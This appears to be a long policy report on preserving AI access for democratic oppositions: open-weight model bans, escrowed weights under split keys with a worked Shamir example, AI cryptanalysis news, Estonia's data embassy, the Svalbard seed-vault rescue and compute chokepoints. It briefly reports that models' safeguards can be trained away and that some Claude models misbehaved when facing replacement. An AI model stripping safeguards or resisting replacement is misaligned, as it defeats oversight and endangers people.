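The American debate has moved between these targets. In the summer of 2025 the Commerce Department drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect domestic supply chains. Another plan would have let companies host the models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches. Axios reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) that officials worried about innovation killed both plans. But some of those officials have since left, and K3 has revived the push for a ban.

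Industry responded with two statements in July. The signatories of the open letter asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions, arguing that open models spread control over AI, lower its cost and help defenders against cyberattacks. In the other statement, 179 start-ups told the administration that a ban would protect incumbents and amount to "a tax on intelligence", according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*. Many of these companies stood to lose business from a ban because they sell the chips and services that run open models, or build products on them. Some opponents of a ban blamed OpenAI and Anthropic for the idea, but OpenAI signed the open letter, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban.

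Supporters of restrictions stressed dependence as well as back doors. Senator Cotton's office cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models, and pointed out that defence contractors were using a coding tool based on Kimi. Amodei called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring models to pass such tests before they enter the American market. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends several tiers of openness based on each model's risk. These proposals are milder than a ban, but under any of them the most capable models might never become open.

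Testing appeals to many people because nobody can watch what users ask an open model, and anyone who holds the weights can train its safeguards away. Those who hold K3's weights may not need to, since the British and American government testing institutes found in July that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

Woodward and Rogoyski's summary of the tests shows that K3's abilities were still limited. On 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. In a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times in ten for the best closed models.

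An opposition can benefit from removing a model's safeguards. If a Chinese model refuses to discuss Chinese politics, for example, exiles can train it to stop refusing. But criminals can also train a model to stop refusing to help with hacking, and Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon far faster than anyone could prepare a defence. This is a strong argument for withholding some future models. The only good answer from an opposition that depends on open weights is that most of its own tasks do not require those abilities.

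By autumn Washington had chosen smaller measures. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had not put the developers on the Entity List, a step that would have required American firms to get licences to supply them. The government was relying on limits on its own purchases and on support for American open models, while American developers built technical defences against distillation. In November Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could carry it out. Khawam thinks export controls can still work at certain chokepoints, though not on weights that are already public. Chips may be one such chokepoint. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that rent significant computing power to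 Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule does not affect K3 but could make its successors harder to train.

### The last vintage

Whether new open models keep coming depends at least as much on Beijing, because Chinese companies now lead in publishing them. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI as well as security and control. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not decided how to balance the two. Nine days before the speech, as CNAS notes, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by barring public release.

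In October Beijing announced draft export controls, which CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke interprets the move as a signal that Beijing could stop the outflow of open weights, not a decision to stop it. China may have reasons to keep releasing them. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that it gives the weights away to sell the technology around them and make other countries dependent on that technology. A policy with that purpose could end once those countries were dependent, or once the models became too valuable to give away.

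If releases stopped, existing copies would still work, but the reserve would contain nothing newer than the last model published. Exiles could improve that model somewhat by connecting it to current news, training it on their own documents and writing better software around it. A real successor would require a large training run and the compute and researchers to carry it out. Distillation would be cheaper, but it requires access to a stronger model, whose developer may be unwilling or under the ruler's control. Anthropic, for instance, introduced new defences in October to stop other companies from copying its models in this way.

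Open models already trail the best closed ones by some months, and once open releases stopped, the gap would grow for as long as closed models improved. Governments have the most reason to stop releases just before open models become good at hacking or designing weapons, so the last open models would probably lack the abilities an opposition would need to confront the ruler's AI directly.

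## Closed model weights in escrow and under split keys

If open releases stopped, any better model would be closed, and a ruler who controlled its developer would also control its weights. The developer could guard against this by giving a copy in advance to someone outside the ruler's reach, with instructions about when to hand it over. Lawyers call this *escrow*, and businesses have long used it for ordinary software.

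### From software to models

Suppose a hospital depends on a small company's scheduling program. If the company goes bankrupt, the hospital still has the program but not the source code, which is needed to repair or update it properly. So the company, as *depositor*, leaves the source code with an *escrow agent* whom both sides trust. The contract lists the *release conditions*, such as bankruptcy, under which the agent must give the code to the hospital, the *beneficiary*. A depositor might hand over an old or incomplete copy, so careful customers pay the agent to verify the deposit, ideally by building a working program from it.

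Nearly all of this gets harder when the deposit is a frontier model. The contract can name the hospital as a paying customer, but the opposition may not exist yet when the developer makes the deposit. A court records a bankruptcy, but there may be no independent court left to record that a ruler has entrenched himself. Model weights are also far more attractive to thieves than scheduling software. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the security company's report with RAND, counts 38 distinct ways to attack them, and the potential attackers range from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. An agent who held a usable copy would need defences as good as the developer's.

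Verification is fairly easy by comparison. The agent can load the model, ask it a few thousand questions and compare its answers with those of the developer's public service. The safest approach is to run this test on the developer's premises, then record the file's fingerprint and encrypt it. Whoever stores the file can then regularly publish a short mathematical proof that they still have it, without revealing it. Such a proof would also work for a file full of zeros, so somebody has to test the model first.

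Developers also know how to move closed weights to another organisation's building. According to *The classified frontier* (2026), an OpenAI representative and armed guards took the weights of o3, then the company's leading reasoning model, to Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025. The weights travelled in locked metal briefcases because the laboratory's Venado supercomputer has no connection to the internet. However, Los Alamos belongs to the US government, and an American opposition would need weights held abroad.

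### Splitting the key

A ruler might bribe or threaten a single escrow agent, so the developer can encrypt the weights and keep the file and its key separately. Nobody can use the encrypted file without the key, so copies can sit in ordinary data centres in several countries. The key is only 256 bits long and fits on a sheet of paper as 64 characters. Using *threshold secret sharing*, the developer splits the key among several holders so that a set number of them can rebuild it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the usual method in 1979.

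Shamir's method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. Suppose the secret is 7. The developer picks a random slope, say 3, and works modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The line is then f(x) = 7 + 3x, and three holders get one point each:

- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13, which leaves 2
- f(3) = 16, which leaves 5

The secret is f(0), which the developer gives to nobody. If holders 1 and 2 meet, they see the value go from 10 to 2 in one step, a change of −8, which is 3 modulo 11. One step back from 10 gives 7. Holders 2 and 3 also find a slope of 3, and two steps back from 2 gives −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Holders 1 and 3 see a change of −5, which is 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so they get the same slope and secret.

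Without another share, holder 1 knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 10 modulo 11. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10, and if it were 4, the slope would be 6. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the developer chose the slope at random, so all eleven secrets remain equally likely. A faster computer would not help holder 1, because the share contains no information about the secret.

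Real schemes use a prime number larger than any possible key. To require four of seven holders, the developer uses a curve with three random coefficients, f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³, where s is the key, and gives each holder one point on it. Any four points determine the curve and so reveal s, but three leave every value of s possible. The seven holders might be universities, courts and national libraries, each in a different country.

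If any four of seven holders can rebuild the key, someone who wants to open the deposit without permission must coerce four of them. Blocking access also requires keeping four from cooperating, since the remaining three can't rebuild the key. With *n* holders and a threshold of *k*, opening takes *k* holders and blocking takes *n* − *k* + 1. These add up to *n* + 1, so for a fixed number of holders, a developer can make opening harder only by making blocking easier, and vice versa.

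| Threshold | Holders to coerce to open it | Holders to lose or silence to block it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 7 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 of 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 of 7 | 6 | 2 |

A ruler who commands the developer already has the model, so he only needs to keep the deposit closed, while criminals and rival states want to open it. The opposition would therefore prefer that opening it require few of the seven key holders, perhaps three, while a developer worried about theft would prefer five or six. Four is a reasonable compromise. If each holder independently had a 20% chance of giving in to pressure, the chance that at least four would give in is 3.3%, compared with 20% for a single agent. But the holders, like copies of open models, may not be independent. If three of them live in countries that rely on the ruler's army for defence, he may get all three by pressing their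 governments, and would then need only one more.

Shares also go missing. If each had a 5% chance of disappearing every year and nobody replaced any, there would be a 29% chance that fewer than four remained after ten years, too few to open the deposit. As long as four remain, the holders can replace lost shares. They can also renew all the shares without rebuilding the key, by adding a random curve that equals 0 at x = 0. In the small example, adding 5x turns the line into 7 + 8x and the shares into 4, 1 and 9, while the secret is still 7. Old shares don't work with new ones. A thief who combined holder 1's old share, 10, with holder 2's new one, 1, would get 8 instead of 7. Regular renewal would therefore keep someone who steals a share or two every few years from collecting enough that match.

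### What AI has done to the encryption

The secrecy of the shares holds however much computing power an attacker has, but the encryption of the file, and of any channel through which the developer sends the shares, is secure only against attackers with limited computing power. AI systems made progress against both kinds of cryptography in 2026, although no published result breaks what a careful escrow would use.

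The escrow would probably encrypt the file with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the American standards agency NIST adopted in 2001. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos had found a better attack on a weakened version of AES. *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles data in ten rounds. The attack works on a version with seven rounds and does not affect full AES. Even against seven rounds, according to the security company Keyfactor, the attacker would need the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ pieces of text chosen by the attacker. An escrow encrypts one file, and a file the size of Kimi K3's has fewer than 2³⁷ pieces.

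Mythos did more damage to HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that experts had been reviewing for two years. In 60 hours of work, it found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength, and HAWK is no longer competing to become a standard. An escrow would not need HAWK, but how quickly Mythos found the attack is a reason for caution about any cipher that must keep a secret for decades.

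Channels usually depend on public-key encryption, which lets people agree on a key without meeting first. All public-key encryption rests on the unproven assumption that some calculations are much easier to do than to undo, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*. The older methods, RSA and elliptic curves, would fail against a large quantum computer, which nobody has built yet. Their main replacement, ML-KEM, is based on problems involving *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. It already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare, typically alongside an older method, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

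On 30 November Anthropic published an algorithm by which a quantum computer could attack the kind of lattice that ML-KEM uses. A panel of outside cryptographers had seen the work two weeks earlier. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) sets out the attack's limits. These lattices consist of blocks of size *n*. For a fixed number of blocks, the attack takes time *n*^O(log *n*), which grows much more slowly with *n* than cryptographers had believed possible. But ML-KEM keeps *n* at 256 and becomes stronger by adding blocks. Even against the smallest version of ML-KEM, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks take vastly fewer and are already infeasible. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and none at all on lattices without this block structure. Ryan (2026),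 in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that use ML-KEM to do nothing for now, since they could make mistakes by changing keys in a hurry.

There is also a new theoretical attack that runs on ordinary computers. In October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how slow some searches must be. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote under Smart's direction, uses the result to derive an attack on structured lattices. The paper states that the attack is not practical. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider) calculates that OpenAI's underlying algorithm is no better than trying every possibility on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

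Official warnings followed on 2 December and are harder to interpret. Three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", which the agencies did not name. They said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. However, one of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), separately called them a "significant threat", according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, cautions against confusing these private disclosures with Anthropic's published papers.

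The NSA also told operators of classified systems to remove several methods it has not approved, some of them common on websites. Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the agency did not say anyone had broken these methods and that it left the lattice standards unchanged. A day later, NIST (2026) said it was still confident in those standards and urged a faster move to them. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that they had no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption. Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* reports that AI has helped to break RSA with numbers of 260 digits and 896 bits, but not the widely used 2,048-bit version.

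An escrow can avoid most of this risk. If the developer sent the key shares over the internet, an eavesdropper could record them and wait for a way to decrypt them. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. Couriers could instead carry the shares on seven sheets of paper, leaving no transmission to record. The encrypted weight file is more exposed, because nobody can improve the encryption on a stolen copy. The developer could encrypt it twice, using unrelated ciphers and separate keys, so that a thief would have to break both. The review group similarly recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations.

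A developer could do without the cipher by applying Shamir's method directly to the weights. Each share would be as large as the model, so seven shares of a model the size of K3 would take up about 11 terabytes, or a few hard disks. No advance in codebreaking would then let anyone recover the weights from fewer than four shares. But each holder would have to guard a disk instead of a sheet of paper, and the developer would need nearly five terabytes of truly random numbers. If a formula generated those numbers, the secrecy would again depend on the limits of an attacker's computing power.

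An American opposition would have a good reason to consider this, though it might seem excessive. The US government knows which systems the private discoveries affect, and a ruler who took over that government would gain that knowledge. The outside experts who also know have promised secrecy, as Soghoian understands it.

### A room that the host may not enter

Escrow holders also need to store the files where the host state won't seize them. Estonia has such a place in Luxembourg, a data centre it calls a *data embassy*. It can hold backups of state records and run critical government services, according to e-Estonia, the government's site about its digital state. The *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg*, which the two prime ministers signed on 20 June 2017, gives it much of the legal protection of an embassy. Luxembourg's police and courts may not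 search the premises or seize anything there, and its officials need Estonia's approval to enter except in an emergency such as a fire. The equipment is immune from legal process. Estonia may encrypt its communications and send them by diplomatic courier. Monaco signed a similar agreement in July 2021, according to *E-embassies in Luxembourg* on luxembourg.public.lu.

Such a room could easily hold model weights, and its legal protection would be valuable. But the room belongs to the Estonian state. That works well if a foreign army occupies Tallinn and the government escapes. If a prime minister cancelled an election instead, their government would still appoint the authorised representative, who could enter and remove everything.

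Either country can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then give the archives and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it cannot identify that representative, it must protect the material as it would its own archives and release it only to a legal representative of Estonia. Luxembourg would in practice have to decide who that representative was, just as states decide which government to recognise after a coup. Exiles could not sign such a treaty, but their country could sign one while it was still a democracy. The treaty could require several institutions to agree before anyone removed a deposit. Even then, the arrangement would depend on the host keeping its word when a hostile and perhaps much stronger government demanded the deposit back.

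### Who decides that the time has come

An escrow contract could name a court to declare that the release condition has been met. An entrenched ruler could replace the judges on the country's own constitutional court, which would otherwise be the natural choice. A foreign or international court would be safer from his interference, but it would be slow and open to pressure from its own government or member states.

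The contract could instead name an observable event, such as a failure to hold a national election within 60 days of the scheduled date. That would miss the many rulers who hold elections on time and make sure they win. It could also open the deposit when an honest government postponed a vote because of a war. Alternatively, the contract could use a *dead man's switch*, which would open the deposit unless the developer sent a signed message every month, but a ruler who commands the developer can make it send the message.

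The simplest solution is to let the holders decide. Each keeps their share until they are convinced that the weights should be released, and the deposit opens when four of the seven have handed theirs over. The choice of holders then matters more than the wording of any condition. The holders would also have to choose a beneficiary, perhaps from several exile groups that each claimed to represent the country.

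The holders could release the weights too late or when they shouldn't. If they wait too long, the model will be outdated by the time the opposition gets it. If they release the weights after a disputed but honest election, they can't take them back, and the losing side has a powerful model. That mistake would do the most harm with a model good at hacking or designing weapons, so holders would probably hesitate longest before releasing one.

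### Opening it once

Four holders need a machine to combine their shares. Whoever controls that machine can copy the key, which opens every copy of the file. The holders could meet in person, use a new computer with no network connection and destroy it afterwards. Cryptographic methods also let several parties decrypt a file together without the full key ever existing on one machine, but they would be slow for a file of this size.

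Those precautions protect the key, but to run the model, the opposition must decrypt the weights on a server, and anyone who controls that server may be able to copy them. Some chips can keep their memory encrypted while running, which makes copying harder, but the opposition would then have to trust the chipmakers, most of which are American. The holders should therefore assume that a model will spread once they release it.

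They can still limit the damage by using a different key for each model, so that opening the 2027 deposit leaves the 2029 deposit closed. They should also practice opening a deposit, using a worthless file with its own key. Otherwise they might discover during a crisis that two holders have lost their envelopes and a third has misread a character.

### Deposits that stop

An escrow contains only what the developer has deposited, and stored models become outdated as new ones appear. Estonia may copy some records to its data embassy in real time and back up others periodically, according to e-Estonia (2020). A model's weights stay fixed between versions, so one deposit for each new version would be enough. Most of the expense would come from testing each model and delivering new key shares.

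Some developers already keep their old models, though for other reasons. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every later model with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic wanted to keep old models available for research and possible future use. It also cited the speculative possibility that models have interests, and tests in which some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, knew of no other AI company that had gone as far. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that model, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the company's first to go through the full retirement process.

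Anthropic's promise usefully includes internal models, since a company's strongest model may be one it has never released. But the promise falls far short of an escrow because it names no outside custodian, beneficiary or release condition. A government that took control of the company would control the archive as well. Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for dividing custody of a frontier model among several countries, and security specialists generally recommend keeping weights in as few places as possible. Encryption and split keys address much of that concern, but a developer would still have to accept that four outsiders could give away its most valuable property.

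A developer might also need its government's permission to deposit weights abroad. American officials could require a licence, as they did in June for foreigners' use of Anthropic's best models. Even without such a rule, a company that depends on the government for contracts, electricity and export licences might drop the escrow if an official asked it to. It could also keep making deposits that were worth little. Testers who compared a deposit with the public service would notice a weakened model, but they would probably miss a hidden loyalty and might never learn that the company had held back its best model.

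A public timetable would at least make a missed deposit visible, and the holders could treat it as a warning. The contract could also make a missed deposit grounds for releasing earlier ones. That would discourage developers from stopping, but also from joining. A democratic legislature could instead require every large developer to take part. A later ruler could repeal that law, but he could not easily recover the deposits already abroad. New deposits would then end around the time he gained control of the developers, possibly years before four holders agreed that he could no longer be removed.

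## The Svalbard seed vault and ICARDA's withdrawal in 2015

Plant scientists have recovered seeds from a reserve abroad, though nobody has yet had to recover an AI model from one. In September 2015 the International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) took back 128 boxes of seed that it had stored in the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, inside a mountain in the Arctic. This was the vault's first withdrawal. ICARDA's main seed collection was near Aleppo, in the middle of the Syrian war. Over the next five years it rebuilt nearly all of the collection in two other countries.

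### The vault's rules

A *genebank* stores seeds of crops and their wild relatives so breeders can use them to develop new varieties. Norway opened the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in 2008 as a backup for the world's genebanks. The vault is on Spitsbergen, an island in the Svalbard archipelago, and keeps seeds at −18°C. In June 2026 it held 1,401,285 samples, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026).

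Norway owns the vault and manages it with two partners. NordGen, the Nordic countries' joint genebank, deals with depositors and handles the boxes. The Crop Trust, which raises money for seed collections around the world, helps pay for the vault. The vault is cheap to operate. NordGen's *Annual Progress Report 2025* puts that year's management costs at 3.8 million Swedish kronor (about €350,000), excluding the building. The partners' agreement runs for ten years from July 2017, so they will need a new one by mid-2027.

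Each depositor signs a standard contract, the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Deposit Agreement* (2021). The vault takes only duplicates of seeds that a genebank already holds. The duplicates stay in sealed envelopes inside sealed boxes and remain the depositor's property. Norway may hand them only to the depositor, to its legal successor or to someone the depositor names. The depositor can ask for its boxes in writing at any time, and Norway has a year to return them. Because the depositor is also the beneficiary, this arrangement avoids the hardest part of an escrow for model weights, which is deciding whether a release condition has been met.

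The seeds have less legal protection than the records in Estonia's data embassy, so depositors largely have to trust Norway to behave well. The contract is governed by Norwegian law and creates no rights under international law. Norway can end a deposit on one year's notice if its policy changes. If its negligence ruins the seeds, it owes only the cost of packing and shipping new ones.

### From Aleppo to the Arctic and back

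ICARDA is an international research centre and does not belong to the Syrian state. Its genebank at Tel Hadya, about 33 kilometres south of Aleppo, held about 141,000 samples, including wheat, barley, lentils and chickpeas. ICARDA was among the vault's first depositors and had sent more than 100,000 duplicates by the time the war began in March 2011. Ola Westengen, who coordinated the vault's operations during the rescue, recalls in Mongabay's *Through war, wildfire and pandemic, the world's seed vaults hold strong* (2020) that Syria still seemed very secure when the Arab Spring started.

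Armed opposition groups took over the centre in 2012, according to Syria Direct's *Seeds against bombs* (2025). ICARDA's staff kept working and sent another 14,363 samples in three shipments, the last of them in January 2014. They timed the shipments around the fighting, and NordGen opened the vault specially to receive them. That brought the total in Svalbard to 116,476 samples, about 83% of the collection. Another 13,939 samples, which had no duplicate anywhere, went to Turkey.

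The organisers avoided publicity for security reasons, but Westengen insists that nobody smuggled anything and that "everything was by the book". The vault's contract requires any plant health certificates that the exporting country's law demands, so a government that wanted to keep the seeds in Syria could probably have done so by refusing to issue the certificates.

When ICARDA asked for its seeds back, the originals still existed. Crop Trust's *Sowing the Seeds for Tomorrow* notes that the cold store at Tel Hadya was still running in 2015, but that staff could no longer use the surrounding land to grow fresh seed. ICARDA normally sent out about 25,000 samples a year, and it could not keep doing so for long without replacing them. The collection was intact but nearly useless, as a model's weights are without chips to run them.

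ICARDA withdrew its deposit in three stages. The sample counts below come from ICARDA and the box counts from NordGen.

| Year | Boxes | Samples to Lebanon | Samples to Morocco | Total samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 128 | 8,781 | 29,290 | 38,071 |
| 2017 | 161 | 19,891 | 34,465 | 54,356 |
| 2019 | 36 | 7,615 | 16,434 | 24,049 |
| All | 325 | 36,287 | 80,189 | 116,476 |

Transport was a minor expense. Crop Trust's *More Than 50,000 Seeds Withdrawn From Seed Vault* puts the organization's contribution to shipments in both directions at just over $75,000 up to 2017.

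Growing the seeds was much more work. A packet holds a few hundred seeds, enough to preserve a variety but too few to share, so the staff had to sow each sample, harvest it, test the new seed for disease, dry it and pack it. From 2016 they regrew more than 30,000 samples a year. Wheat and barley are fairly easy to grow in bulk. Some other species need pollen from a different plant. In Lebanon the staff grow these in 200 cages, which keep varieties from mixing, and put bumblebees inside to carry the pollen.

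The seeds retrieved in 2015 and 2017 all germinated well, according to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished*, and by September 2020 ICARDA had regrown everything it had withdrawn. By its own count, ICARDA sent 71,229 fresh duplicates back to the vault between 2017 and October 2019. At the end of 2025 it had 124,658 samples there, more than before the first withdrawal.

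The Italian Trade Agency's *Rehabilitation of ICARDA's Gene Bank in Syria Boosts Food Security* (2026), which passes on a report from Syria's state news agency, describes looting and wrecked laboratories at Tel Hadya and the loss of every sample stored there. But ICARDA permanently lost fewer than 2,000 samples because it had copies in Svalbard and other genebanks.

### What the rescue depended on

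ICARDA deposited about 88% of its Svalbard holdings before the war started. Genebanks can make deposits during a war, but these tend to be small or late. Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026) reports that Ukraine made its first deposit since 2022 in October 2026, sending 773 samples. Sudan's genebank rescued seeds from the country's civil war in 2024, and NordGen had to dry and repack them in Sweden before they could enter the vault the next year. Copying a model takes hours, so a war would delay a developer much less, though a ruler's order could still stop the deposits.

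ICARDA also survived the loss of its headquarters. It already had a research station in Lebanon, and Morocco's national agricultural institute gave it a second site. Donors paid for new buildings and years of extra fieldwork. One of its scientists told Nature Middle East (2020) that moving experienced staff from Aleppo to Lebanon had been easy, and that government funding and facilities were critical. If the staff had scattered, Norway could have kept the seeds frozen for decades with no one to return them to. The vault's managers know this and accept deposits only from genebanks that can grow new seed when they need it.

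Ownership was never in dispute, mostly because ICARDA did not answer to the Syrian government. A national genebank would not have that independence. An institute in Pyongyang has 5,700 samples in Svalbard, and if North Korean exiles asked for them, Norway would have to refuse, because the exiles are neither the depositor nor its successor. National institutions, including universities, own about 40% of the vault's samples. These deposits have the same weakness as Estonia's data embassy, because whoever takes over the government can usually appoint the person who signs for them. An opposition would therefore want any stored weights to be owned by an international body like ICARDA, with staff and a legal existence outside the country.

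Norway, finally, had nothing to gain from keeping the boxes. It stores seeds for Russia and Ukraine and for both Koreas, and in 2025 the vault's advisory panel stressed that the vault keeps depositors' trust by staying out of politics. Depositors must also make the same plant material available to breeders and researchers elsewhere, so a sealed box contains little worth stealing. Open-weight models are also available elsewhere, but a closed frontier model would tempt its host to use it and the ruler to demand it back. Norway faced no such temptation, and apparently no such demand, when ICARDA's letter arrived, so its good conduct is weak evidence of how a host would treat a reserve of AI models.

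### Seeds and model weights

Model weights are easier to store than seeds. Seeds slowly die even in the cold, and NordGen warns that depositors will have to replace the older samples. To find out how long seeds last, it has set up a 100-year experiment with germination tests every ten years, starting in 2030. Weights only need to be copied to a new disk occasionally. The copy is exact and takes an afternoon, whereas ICARDA needed five years of sowing and harvesting to reproduce its seeds.

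Stored seeds are easier to put to use than stored model weights. ICARDA could find the soil, water and labour it needed in Lebanon and Morocco without asking permission from anyone connected with the war. Each harvest also provides more seed to plant. If every seed yields 20, 300 seeds become 6,000 after one season and 120,000 after two. Running a model doesn't produce more chips, so exiles who start with one server still have one a year later, unless they earn or raise the money for another and someone agrees to sell it to them.

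Seeds also stay useful longer than models do. *Siria recupera semillas de trigo de hace un siglo* (Alawi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Syria received 231 samples of bread wheat from the John Innes Centre in Britain, from a collection that the Cambridge researcher Arthur Watkins assembled between 1920 and 1930. Syrian breeders want them because they may help produce varieties better suited to a changing climate. Wheat this old can carry traits that have vanished from farmers' fields. An old model, by contrast, can seldom do anything that a newer one can't, and it becomes less useful against a ruler's AI each time that AI improves.

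An old model is less likely to contain a hidden loyalty to the ruler if its developer deposited it well before he took control. A later government might therefore prefer it to a more capable model, at least for sensitive work.

The biggest difference between ICARDA's seed collection and a reserve of compute, model weights and talent is that ICARDA had no rival. The groups that occupied Tel Hadya were not breeding better crops that could make the collection in Svalbard obsolete. The rescue is good evidence that an institution can store something abroad, get it back and use it to start again, but it doesn't show whether a reserve can keep up with an opponent who is improving.

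Other Syrian seeds did face an opponent, Bashar al-Assad's army, which besieged opposition districts during the war and blocked their supplies. Ibrahim al-Youssef, a seed farmer from near Aleppo, told Syria Direct that women brought seeds in from Lebanon, hidden in their clothes or in bags of spice, and paid bribes at army checkpoints. People under siege grew food on rooftops. This is a small example of a fixed threshold, since a tomato plant feeds a family equally well whatever weapons the army outside has. The food helped people endure the sieges but did not end them.

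Seeds and skills kept abroad became useful inside Syria again when Assad fell in December 2024, though neither the vault nor the smuggled seeds had caused his fall. Al-Youssef went home on 9 December with what he had learned on a farm in Lebanon, and now grows seed and gives it to his neighbours. According to Food Online (2026), ICARDA was working at Tel Hadya again by June 2026 and had opened a seed health laboratory in Aleppo.

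The case mainly supports one of the three standards a reserve might have to meet, the means to rebuild. The smuggled seeds slightly support a fixed threshold, and nothing in the case supports parity. Rebuilding was also slow, taking ICARDA five years to regrow its deposit even with experienced staff, land in two countries and patient donors. Breeders could wait or look elsewhere in the meantime. A new government whose public services depended on the old ruler's AI could not wait that long, so it would need the servers and engineers to be ready before he fell.

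## Who could cut off offshore compute

If an opposition sets up servers abroad before the ruler falls, it may have to keep them running for years, and it cannot do that alone. Suppose exiles own 1,000 AI chips in a data centre in Portugal. An American company designed the chips, a Taiwanese company made them with Dutch machines, and a Korean company supplied the memory. To keep the chips running, the exiles also need software, a site operator, electricity and a bank that will handle their payments.

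The exiles are *independent* of the ruler at one of these layers if they could still get what they need there after he banned his own companies from helping them and pressed other countries to do the same. They may be independent at only some layers. National data centres have the same problem. Woodward and Rogoyski report that they mostly move a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

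At most layers, a ruler can stop new supply, which would keep the exiles from expanding or replacing broken parts, but can't disable the chips they already have.

### Eight layers

| Layer | Who controls it now | When a working cluster would feel a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google and other American companies; Huawei in China | When chips need replacing |
| Fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan, with Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC well behind | When chips need replacing |
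| Lithography machines | ASML in the Netherlands | After years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | When chips need replacing |
| Software and firmware | Mostly the chip designers | After months |
| Cloud operator | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and smaller companies | Within hours, if the exiles rent |
| Electricity | The host state and its utilities | Within minutes or days |
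| Finance | Banks, and the US Treasury for payments in dollars | Within days or weeks |

*Chip design.* If Nvidia refused to sell to the exiles, their existing chips would still work. If the US government had ordered the refusal, AMD could not supply them either, because it is also American. Huawei's chips are weaker, and the Chinese government would have a say in who got them. Smuggling is possible but risky for the sellers. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that computers with its chips were being smuggled into China. In March, American prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). A well-known exile group with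 one data centre would also find it harder to hide than China's many buyers do.

The US government can control whom TSMC supplies, even though TSMC is a Taiwanese chipmaker. In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended its export rules to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment or software, and by mid-September TSMC had stopped shipping to Huawei. Huawei stockpiled chips during those four months and later turned to SMIC, whose technology is years behind TSMC's. A small opposition could not do the same, because no factory would set up a production line for a few thousand chips.

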